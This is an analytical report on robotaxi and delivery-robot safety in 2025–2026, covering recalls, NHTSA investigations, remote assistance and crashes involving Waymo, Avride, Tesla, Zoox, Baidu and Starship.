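The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the filing for recall 26E086, which lists eight incidents of Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. This recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. The filing gives a total of 4,488 vehicles, though some early coverage repeated the June total of 3,871, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes.

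Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

Sources give two dates for when three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A California DMV spokesperson gave 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The recall filing gives 9 November, which is more likely to be right. Waymo had to set out the order of events for NHTSA, and its account depends on these entries coming after the update of 6 November. The later date also fits with California barring Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. An entry on 5 November would belong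 with the eight earlier entries, so the spokesperson may have had a different closure in mind.

By raw count, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes almost as often after the June update as before it, with 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 entries within 40 days in the autumn. The comparison is rough because Waymo was running more cars by the autumn, and without the freeway mileage for each period nobody can calculate whether the rate per mile had fallen. The published details also do not establish that the same fault caused both groups of entries. They do show that the cars still could not reliably stay out of closed lanes. Waymo had now responded to such entries three times, with the operational measures after Phoenix, the June update and the November update, and further entries followed each response.

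Waymo was slower to stop freeway driving in November than in May, and this time California acted first. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide about a week after the three entries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. Freeway service had been running in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. As with floods, the interim remedy is to keep the cars away from the hazard. This should be more dependable for freeways, because a company can tell a freeway from a city street far more easily than it can predict a flood.

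Waymo described the November recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving environments.

### Police directing traffic

The companion recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision, so Waymo's statement that nobody crashed applies to the school bus and closed-lane recalls but not to all five. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, which suggests that the car started moving when it could no longer see the officer.

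If so, the fault resembles earlier ones at Uber and Cruise. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, and Cruise's car lost track of a woman it had been following a moment before. A human driver assumes that an officer's order still stands when a lorry passes between them, but software has to store the order explicitly, along with a rule for when it expires. If the order expires too late, the car will block an intersection after the officer has gone.

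Waymo finished installing the update for this fault on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It is too early to judge whether the update works.

Neither of the November recalls, as the press has described them, clearly covers another incident that mattered to California's regulator. Police were running a traffic break on a freeway, weaving patrol cars across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them on the shoulder until they blocked its way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, discusses the incident together with the recall on manual traffic control. In both cases, the car had to put an improvised police instruction ahead of the normal rules. But a traffic break does not take place at an intersection, and the lanes behind the patrol cars stay open, though traffic is slow, so the incident may need a separate remedy.

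### Did the school bus update work?

NHTSA has reopened that question with recall query RQ26006, which is dated 6 November 2026, was announced three days later and covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, the agency investigates whether a company's remedy has fixed the defect it reported. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the update. The agency will also assess what caused the later incidents, Claims Journal reported.

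The update may have prevented many illegal passes, even though most of the incidents came after it. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation, and almost a year passed from then until the query, or about 38 weeks excluding 12 weeks of school holidays. Even with a fleet of constant size, the number of incidents per week could have fallen by three-quarters and the later period would still contain more than half the total. But a recall remedy is supposed to remove a defect, not just make it less frequent, and NHTSA's finding is strong evidence that Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses.

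Waymo's own count of citations does not cover the period after the update was fully installed. The last of the 12 citations it reported to NHTSA in December 2025 was on 14 November, when it was still installing the update, and the notice does not indicate whether the car cited already had it. Waymo has said that the update was in place by mid-November and was meant to keep its cars stationary at school buses. The news report on the query included no reply from the company about citations or violations since then.

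The later incidents could have several causes, and the repair depends on which is responsible. The new ranking might fail in some encounters, so that cars still move off to clear the way for a bus. In that case, the recall did not do what Waymo told NHTSA it would. A car might instead miss the flashing lights or misjudge whether the law requires it to stop on a particular road, and the original update could still have worked as Waymo described. The fault may also lie outside the software, since a remote assistant's error contributed to one illegal pass on 12 January 2026. NHTSA is also investigating the collision that month in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, but it is treating that case separately from the recall query.

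## What has gone wrong at other robotaxi operators?

Waymo's American rivals run smaller fleets, and some of their cars still carry a person who can take over. In 2025 and 2026 NHTSA examined Avride's lane changes and Zoox's sudden braking, and Tesla's robotaxis appeared in more than 40 federal incident reports. Chinese operators also had injuries and breakdowns, but these are much harder for outsiders to examine. Ranking the companies by crash totals would be misleading because their fleets drive different distances in different conditions, other drivers cause many of the crashes, and NHTSA warns that one crash can appear in several reports.

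### Avride: moving over without room

Avride, a startup that fits its driving system to ordinary cars, began carrying the public in Dallas on 3 December 2025 through Uber's ride-hailing platform. Avride keeps a safety driver in every car. Five months later, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26003, into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the system was driving in every crash, with the safety driver in the driver's seat. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury, in Dallas in December 2025. The injury did not require hospital treatment, according to The Machine Record.

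NHTSA's investigators reviewed video of every crash. Some cars had changed lanes into the path of a vehicle alongside, or straight into it. Others had failed to slow for a vehicle that was stopped ahead or entering their lane, or had hit stationary objects that partly blocked the way. NHTSA wrote that this driving might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", and might also break traffic law. Carrier Management (2026) gave the phrase as "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability", which is not the agency's exact wording.

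NHTSA did not define "assertiveness" or "competence", but the crashes suggest what it meant. Assertiveness is how readily a driver claims space that someone else may want. Every car needs some, since one that waits for a perfect gap can get stuck behind a parked lorry. It becomes inappropriate when the car moves over and leaves the other driver to make room. Competence is more basic and includes noticing a stopped vehicle and slowing down in time, which even a very timid car could fail to do.

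A crash in Austin in April 2026, which was not one of the 16, shows the first problem. According to Avride's filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an Avride car came up behind a work truck blocking the right lane. The car signalled, moved left and hit the side of a pickup driving straight ahead in the left lane. Nobody reported an injury.

Some of the 16 cases are less clear. In February, an SUV turned left without signalling across the lane of an Avride car, according to another Avride report copied by Platform Aeronaut. A court might well blame the SUV's driver, but NHTSA can still reasonably ask whether a competent driver in the Avride car's position would have seen the turn coming and braked.

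Avride responded that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, but outsiders can't check this without the mileage figures. In August it filed a recall of 223 vehicles, acknowledging in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could merge, veer or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or leaving it enough room. The software could make these wrong moves "with high confidence" and with too little warning for the safety driver to prevent a collision.

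By then Avride had released three software updates, between January and March, that restricted sideways moves and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. The last update reached every car on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. Avride decided that the fault called for a recall only on 13 August, after a review prompted by NHTSA's request for information. It seems to have fixed the behaviour as ordinary development work and treated it as a safety defect only after NHTSA asked for information.

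The repair may not work reliably, because it blocks a lane change only when the software identifies a conflict, and the original fault was that the software could be confidently wrong. A further update, which had reached 60 percent of the fleet by 8 August, warns the safety driver of a coming collision. It may help, but it also depends on the software detecting the problem. The recall covers only sideways moves. Avride's notice offers no remedy for cars that failed to slow for stopped vehicles or hit stationary objects, which NHTSA was also investigating.

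### Tesla: minor crashes and an untested allegation

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee aboard each to monitor it. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the first substantial crash total. Tesla initially withheld its descriptions of the crashes, but in May 2026 it released them for all 17 it had reported by then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the driving system was not at fault in most of them, though a few were worrying. Electrek had criticised Tesla for its secrecy, so it had no obvious reason to favour the company. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, also found human drivers at fault in many of the crashes. Both analyses relied on Tesla's own descriptions, however.

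Tesla's next batch of four crashes was similarly mixed. Electrek (2026) judged that the other party caused two of them, including one in which a truck stopped abruptly, then reversed into the front of a Tesla. Another, in Houston, involved a remote operator.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the car's safety certification the same day (NHTSA, *OVSC Resume*, 2026). By mid-November, the federal data contained eight Cybercab crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, involved versions with manual controls and a person supervising.

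Most of the Cybercab crashes seem minor. One car hit a pothole at 5 mph, and a driver ran into the back of another in traffic. A third crossed a pavement and came down off the kerb at 3 mph, which did little harm but would worry anyone walking there. An Austin crash at 5 mph caused an injury that Tesla classed as minor, although it involved a hospital. The injury entry for a crash with a passenger car at 53 mph is "unknown". This is the most important gap, because a car at 53 mph has more than 100 times the kinetic energy it has at 5 mph.

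Loynds criticises Tesla for relying on cameras without lidar, but does not trace any of the eight crashes to that choice. He also notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, some with poles and dumpsters. However, companies file these reports only after crashes, so a takeover that went well would never appear in them. The reports are evidence that Tesla's remote operators have caused collisions, but not of how often.

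In September 2026, a Tesla Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone. One rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the event with Tesla's federal report number.

A more serious accusation against Tesla, that its robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones, remains unproven. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate it and supplied three links to video. The agency opened petition DP26010 on 9 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and lists no crashes or injuries. Opening the petition commits NHTSA only to evaluating the claim and deciding whether to grant the petition.

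Three videos could be enough to justify an investigation, because the cars share their software. To be convincing, each video would have to show the car's speed, that the automated system was driving, and that the lower limit was in effect, since many school zones have one only at certain hours. If the claim is true, it matters even without a crash, because a child who steps out in front of a car is much less likely to be killed at 20 mph than at 35.

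### Zoox: five recalls in 16 months

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs purpose-built robotaxis along with converted test cars that carry safety drivers. It filed five software recalls between March 2025 and July 2026.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Fault | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-019 | 13 March 2025 | 258 | Braked hard without need | Four collisions, three people injured |
| 25E-029 | 1 May 2025 | 270 | Wrongly predicted that a car edging out of a driveway would keep going | Collision in Las Vegas, no injuries |
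| 25E-037 | 22 May 2025 | 270 | Could stop detecting a person lying beside it | E-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi, minor injuries |
| 25E-090 | 22 December 2025 | 332 | Crossed lane lines near intersections | 62 crossings, no collisions |
| 26E-044 | 16 July 2026 | 105 | Might not detect heavy smoke | Robotaxi drove into a fire scene, no injuries |

Hard braking by Zoox vehicles did the most harm. Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles and were hurt. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency found that Zoox's system had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user, meaning someone not enclosed in a vehicle.

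NHTSA (2025) explained in its recall letter that Zoox's software could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. Braking for the motorcyclist makes a rear-end collision more likely. Zoox had updated its fleet by November 2024, and NHTSA closed the investigation after seeing data that the incidents had stopped. Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that hard braking has also injured test drivers at Zoox and Waymo.

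The Las Vegas crash on 8 April 2025 came from a bad prediction. A passenger car was edging out of a driveway towards an empty robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would pull out, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to let it pass, according to Claims Journal (2025). By then, the robotaxi could not avoid a collision. Zoox told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that it had found through simulation that this would happen only above 40 mph.

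Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after that crash. Two days later it let them return to areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and it had updated every car within nine days. It stopped them again a month later, after an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explained that a car stopped or moving at less than about 1 mph could lose track of a person lying right next to it. Zoox's separate system for detecting impacts and alerting remote staff evidently did not keep this car still.

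The lane crossings took much longer to fix. On 26 August 2025 a robotaxi turned right too widely and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Over the next 15 weeks Zoox found 62 cases in which its cars had crossed a lane line unnecessarily. It listed several causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), including unexpected changes of route, mislabelled double-parked vehicles and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. A November update addressed only some of the cases, and the second update did not reach the fleet until 19 December. Zoox's chronology lists no pause in driverless operation during that time. Nobody had been hurt, but an oncoming driver who failed to notice a stopped robotaxi could have hit it head-on.

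In June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox noted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that firefighters had not put out cones before the robotaxi arrived. That is a fair point, but a human driver can usually tell from the smoke that something is wrong. Zoox said it had no record of any similar event. The top US car safety official has complained more broadly of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

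### China: what outsiders can check

China has no public crash database like the American one, so outsiders depend on the police, the companies and the press for information. The cases that follow are therefore examples, not a complete record.

Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle?* (October 2026) reported that a passenger in Shenzhen suffered minor injuries when their hand got caught in a Pony.ai vehicle. The traffic police reviewed the full video and ruled it an accidental event rather than a traffic collision. Pony.ai blamed the passenger and denied any flaw in the car's safety design or driving system. The ruling is good evidence that the injury happened and that no road crash caused it, but it does not settle whether a better design would have protected the passenger from their own mistake.

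The largest known disruption was in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic and stranded some of their passengers. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. The page also lists an alleged collision between a Baidu robotaxi and a pedestrian, for which the database has only one report.

Press reports like these can usually establish that something happened, especially when the police confirm it, but they are much weaker on causes. Public records of the Las Vegas crash show which Zoox software was at fault, what it predicted and when the company replaced it. Nothing comparable is public for the Shenzhen injury. Press coverage also favours dramatic events, such as a hundred cars stalling, and a robotaxi that scrapes a parked van may never make the news. The small number of known cases is therefore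 poor evidence that Chinese robotaxis crash less.

The same gap makes favourable safety claims hard to check. In November 2026 Baidu's co-founder Robin Li said Apollo Go's safety record was about 10 times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Outsiders would need Baidu's crash count, its definition of a crash, the distance its cars had driven and comparable figures for human drivers on similar roads to test this. Li may be right, but his claim deserves little weight until Baidu publishes those figures.

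### Too bold and too cautious

Avride's cars moved over when they should have waited. Zoox's cars had nearly the opposite fault. They braked for dangers that were not there, and motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Correcting either fault too far can produce the other. Uber had delayed its software's hard braking to avoid false alarms, and its car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A company can trade one risk for the other by changing how much evidence the software needs before it acts, but it has to improve the software's predictions to reduce both.

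Other faults recur across companies. Zoox's robotaxi began to move beside a fallen scooter rider 19 months after Cruise's car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The causes differed in detail, but both cars had lost track of a person next to them. Zoox's clumsy efforts to keep intersections clear also resemble Waymo's school bus fault, in which the cars drove on to get out of the way. Companies with separately developed software keep making similar mistakes, which suggests that these situations are hard for the technology in general and that operators do not test thoroughly enough for failures their competitors have already had in public.

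Tesla's remote operator crashes are a different kind of failure because a person was controlling the car. A software update cannot fix an operator's poor view of the street or slow reaction, but it could limit the car's speed or stop the car before it hits a pole.

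## How well do safety drivers and remote assistants catch mistakes?

A safety driver was in the driver's seat in all 16 Avride crashes that NHTSA set out to investigate. Safety drivers see the road directly and can brake within a second or two of noticing a mistake. Remote assistants work in an office, usually learn of a problem only when the car sends a question, and take several seconds to answer.

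At 40 mph, a car covers about 59 feet every second. If a safety driver takes a second and a half to react, the car travels 88 feet before the brakes come on. If a remote assistant takes five seconds to answer, it travels nearly 300 feet. Only the safety driver can prevent a collision that is about to happen. A remote assistant can help a car that has already slowed or stopped because its software has low confidence in what to do next.

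### Watching a system that rarely fails

Safety drivers may do nothing for hours and then have to do exactly the right thing within seconds. Psychologists have long known that people are bad at this. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described an experiment in which people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step a second. About 12 times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and the observer had to press a key. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent within the first half-hour and then fell more slowly.

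Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers who supervised cars with highly reliable automation on a track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to step in. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it after half an hour of faultless driving. Uber installed cameras after its fatal crash to detect drivers looking away, but these would probably not have flagged any of those 21.

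One surprise on a test track is weak evidence of how trained safety drivers behave over months of work. But the mechanism should apply to them too, because every uneventful mile gives them another reason to trust the system. Suppose an early version of the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert driver misses one mistake in 100. The driver then misses one mistake every 10,000 miles. If a better version makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses one in 10, the driver still misses one every 10,000 miles. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a company's software could make a tenth as many dangerous mistakes without its supervised tests becoming safer.

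### Crashes with a safety driver aboard

In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) presented NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Despite the title, most of the vehicles had no safety driver. Among the 1,437 crashes of light vehicles, the driverless share rose from 5 percent in 2021 to 89 percent in the first half of 2025, as companies drove more driverless miles.

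Judging from the yearly percentages, about 400 of the light vehicles that crashed had a safety driver aboard. In about 270 of these crashes the system was still driving at impact, and in about 90 the safety driver had deliberately taken over. Many of the safety drivers had little chance to help, so the low number of takeovers doesn't necessarily mean they performed poorly. The system was still driving in 30 sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and in 29 of them the other vehicle hit the test car. About a quarter of those 29 test cars were standing still.

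Some collisions happened even after the safety driver took over. In the same kind of sideswipe, the test car hit the other vehicle in 8 of the 24 cases where the safety driver had taken control. People tend to take over when a situation is already going wrong, so this does not mean that the safety drivers drove worse than the software. In one car park, a safety driver took control and reversed away from a car that was backing towards them, but the other car kept coming and hit the front of the test car.

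Espeland made no safety claims, and the data are not enough to determine what share of mistakes safety drivers catch. Successful interventions go unreported, as with Tesla's remote takeovers, and the analysis includes no mileage. Companies could estimate the share by simulating what each car would have done if the driver had not stepped in.

### What companies disclosed about remote staff

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote assistance worked. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report did not come from a Senate committee, and it relied on what the companies chose to answer.

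In most companies' systems, remote staff can only advise, and the automated system decides whether and how to follow the advice. If nobody answers a request for help, the vehicle should reach a safe state by itself. An Aurora truck, for example, would pull off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo wrote in its own letter that its requests for remote help are not designed for avoiding collisions.

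| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can they move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
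| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph; used only in training as of February 2026 |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey treated communication delays between vehicles and remote staff as a serious danger, especially for Waymo's staff in the Philippines. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second from the Philippines matters little when a person then needs several seconds to study the scene. Delay matters much more for Tesla, whose staff can control a car directly, because a car traveling at 10 mph moves more than four feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

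The office's argument about driving licences was stronger. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine licence. Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars drive and leaves the most complex emergencies to its American staff, but even a simple question can depend on American traffic law.

Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Neither company published error rates, so outsiders cannot judge whether the longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

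None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential. May Mobility added that companies measure them differently, and Waymo argued that the raw number would mislead because its cars resolve most questions before anyone answers. Waymo could address that objection by publishing both the total number of requests and the number in which a person's answer changed what the car did. The companies also said little about crashes and near misses involving remote advice. Motional said it had had none, while Waymo and May Mobility withheld the details as confidential.

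Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles.

### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that. The account below comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

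At about 7.55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none crashed.

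The wrong answer was worse than no answer because it removed the uncertainty that was keeping the car stopped. Without a reply, the car would probably have stayed where it was until the bus pulled in its stop arms, causing only a short delay.

A car's ability to reject advice is little protection against this kind of error. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse. In Austin, the assistant answered the very question that the software had been unable to settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software is 90 percent sure the signals are active and treats assistants as right 99 percent of the time. When an assistant answers no, the probability that the signals are active becomes:

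(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

One wrong answer from a remote assistant changed the software's estimate from near-certain that the car should wait to near-certain that it could go. Waymo has not published how its software weighs such answers. Requiring a second assistant to agree before a car passes a school bus would be safer, because hitting a child is far worse than waiting too long.

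The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered no. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because the car had been standing there long enough for four other vehicles to pass the bus. The agent may also have been rushing, since Waymo assesses its agents on speed as well as accuracy, but nothing published so far links time pressure to this error.

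### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waited at the intersection for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not adapted them to its larger fleet.

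The cars managed fairly well through the afternoon. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m., nearly six hours after the first signals failed. In a filing with the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. One car could stop several times, so this total does not support accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars. It also includes stops in ordinary traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

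According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), at least three of the stalled cars also directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a public hearing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

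A backlog of requests to remote assistants can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening the fleet sends 25 a minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 requests every minute.

- The queue grows by 20 requests a minute, the difference between 60 and 40.
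- After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue now will wait 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes, probably in an intersection.
- If the rate then drops back to 25, the assistants can clear only 15 waiting requests a minute, so the queue takes another 20 minutes to disappear.

In practice, waiting cars would send fewer new questions, which would slow the growth. But they would also block traffic and create confusing situations, which might lead other cars to send questions too. Smith, the legal scholar, observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order.

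A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. One assistant for every 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, when one car is blocked by a fallen branch and another by a double-parked van, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need help with the same problem within the same hour.

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). That seems right, because the software could cross dark signals, but Waymo let cars keep joining a queue that its staff could not clear. Waymo told the hearing that it had kept operating so that passengers could finish their trips, and that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. The first reason justifies finishing trips, but not accepting new ones.

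Waymo now has an alert for surges in questions about dark traffic signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. In the invented example, cutting the 35 extra requests a minute to 14 would bring the total to 39, just within what the assistants can handle. But this fix is specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, cars might ask about rubble, closed bridges and people directing traffic all at once, and Waymo would need to add staff or take its cars off the road sooner. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose when it would increase its capacity.

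### Wuhan

The cause of the Baidu robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 is less certain. Caixin Global (2026) reported that cars began stalling at 8.57 p.m. and that there were minor collisions. The police suspected a system failure. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in the software or in the cars' connection to remote servers had triggered a "safe stop" in many cars at once, but the investigation was still open at the time.

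Passengers had trouble getting human help here too. Gioino (2026) reported that cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping some people for up to two hours. One man sat in the middle of a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides. His calls to the number on the car's screen cut off automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The Republic described another car where the screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone.

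Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that has lost its connection, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars do it on busy roads. American fleets could have the same problem. Motional and Nuro program their cars to reach a safe state if they lose contact with remote staff, and Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over. If a mobile network failed across a city, a whole fleet might try to stop within minutes, and the remote assistants couldn't connect to the cars to help.

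## What harm have delivery robots and humanoid robots done in public?

A delivery robot weighs far less than a car and moves at about walking pace, but it can injure people without touching them. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies robot crossed a road on a red light in Tallinn, Estonia. A city bus braked hard, and the bus company reported up to nine injured passengers. Humanoid robots have hurt people through direct contact, including a child whom one kicked in the stomach at a show in China. Outsiders know much less about these machines than about self-driving cars, because NHTSA requires car companies to report injuries, while robot operators generally have no such duty.

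### A red light in Tallinn

The crash happened at about 6 p.m. on a Monday, at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets. According to the bus company, Tallinn Transport, whose account is summarised in Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), the robot approached from Tehnika Street and entered a pedestrian crossing against the light. The bus driver and other road users noticed it coming. The driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The bus still hit the robot, and an onboard camera recorded the bus pushing it across the road, according to Kaper (2026) in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*.

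Tallinn Transport said that up to nine people were injured, but Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, changed this to "at least nine". For the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, referred only to several injured people. Sources also differ on who ran the robot, which could matter to a passenger who seeks damages. Kaper describes it as belonging to Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, whereas The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* names Starship as the operator.

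A rough calculation explains how a knee-high machine could bring down people inside a bus. A standing adult's centre of mass is about a metre above the floor, and their toes reach about 15 centimetres in front of it. Without a handhold, they start to tip forwards once the bus slows at more than:

(0.15 ÷ 1.0) × 9.8 ≈ 1.5 metres per second squared

A bus making an emergency stop slows at three or four times that rate. The driver still had good reason to brake, since a low shape rolling into the road after dark might be a child on a scooter. A robot's low weight limits the harm when it hits someone, but it doesn't protect people in vehicles that brake or swerve to avoid it.

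### Starship's explanation

Starship blamed a misread signal. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), its chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that it was dark and that an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light interfered with the robot's reading of it. He said the pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from where the robot stood, which made them harder to tell apart. He added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that Starship intended to fix it.

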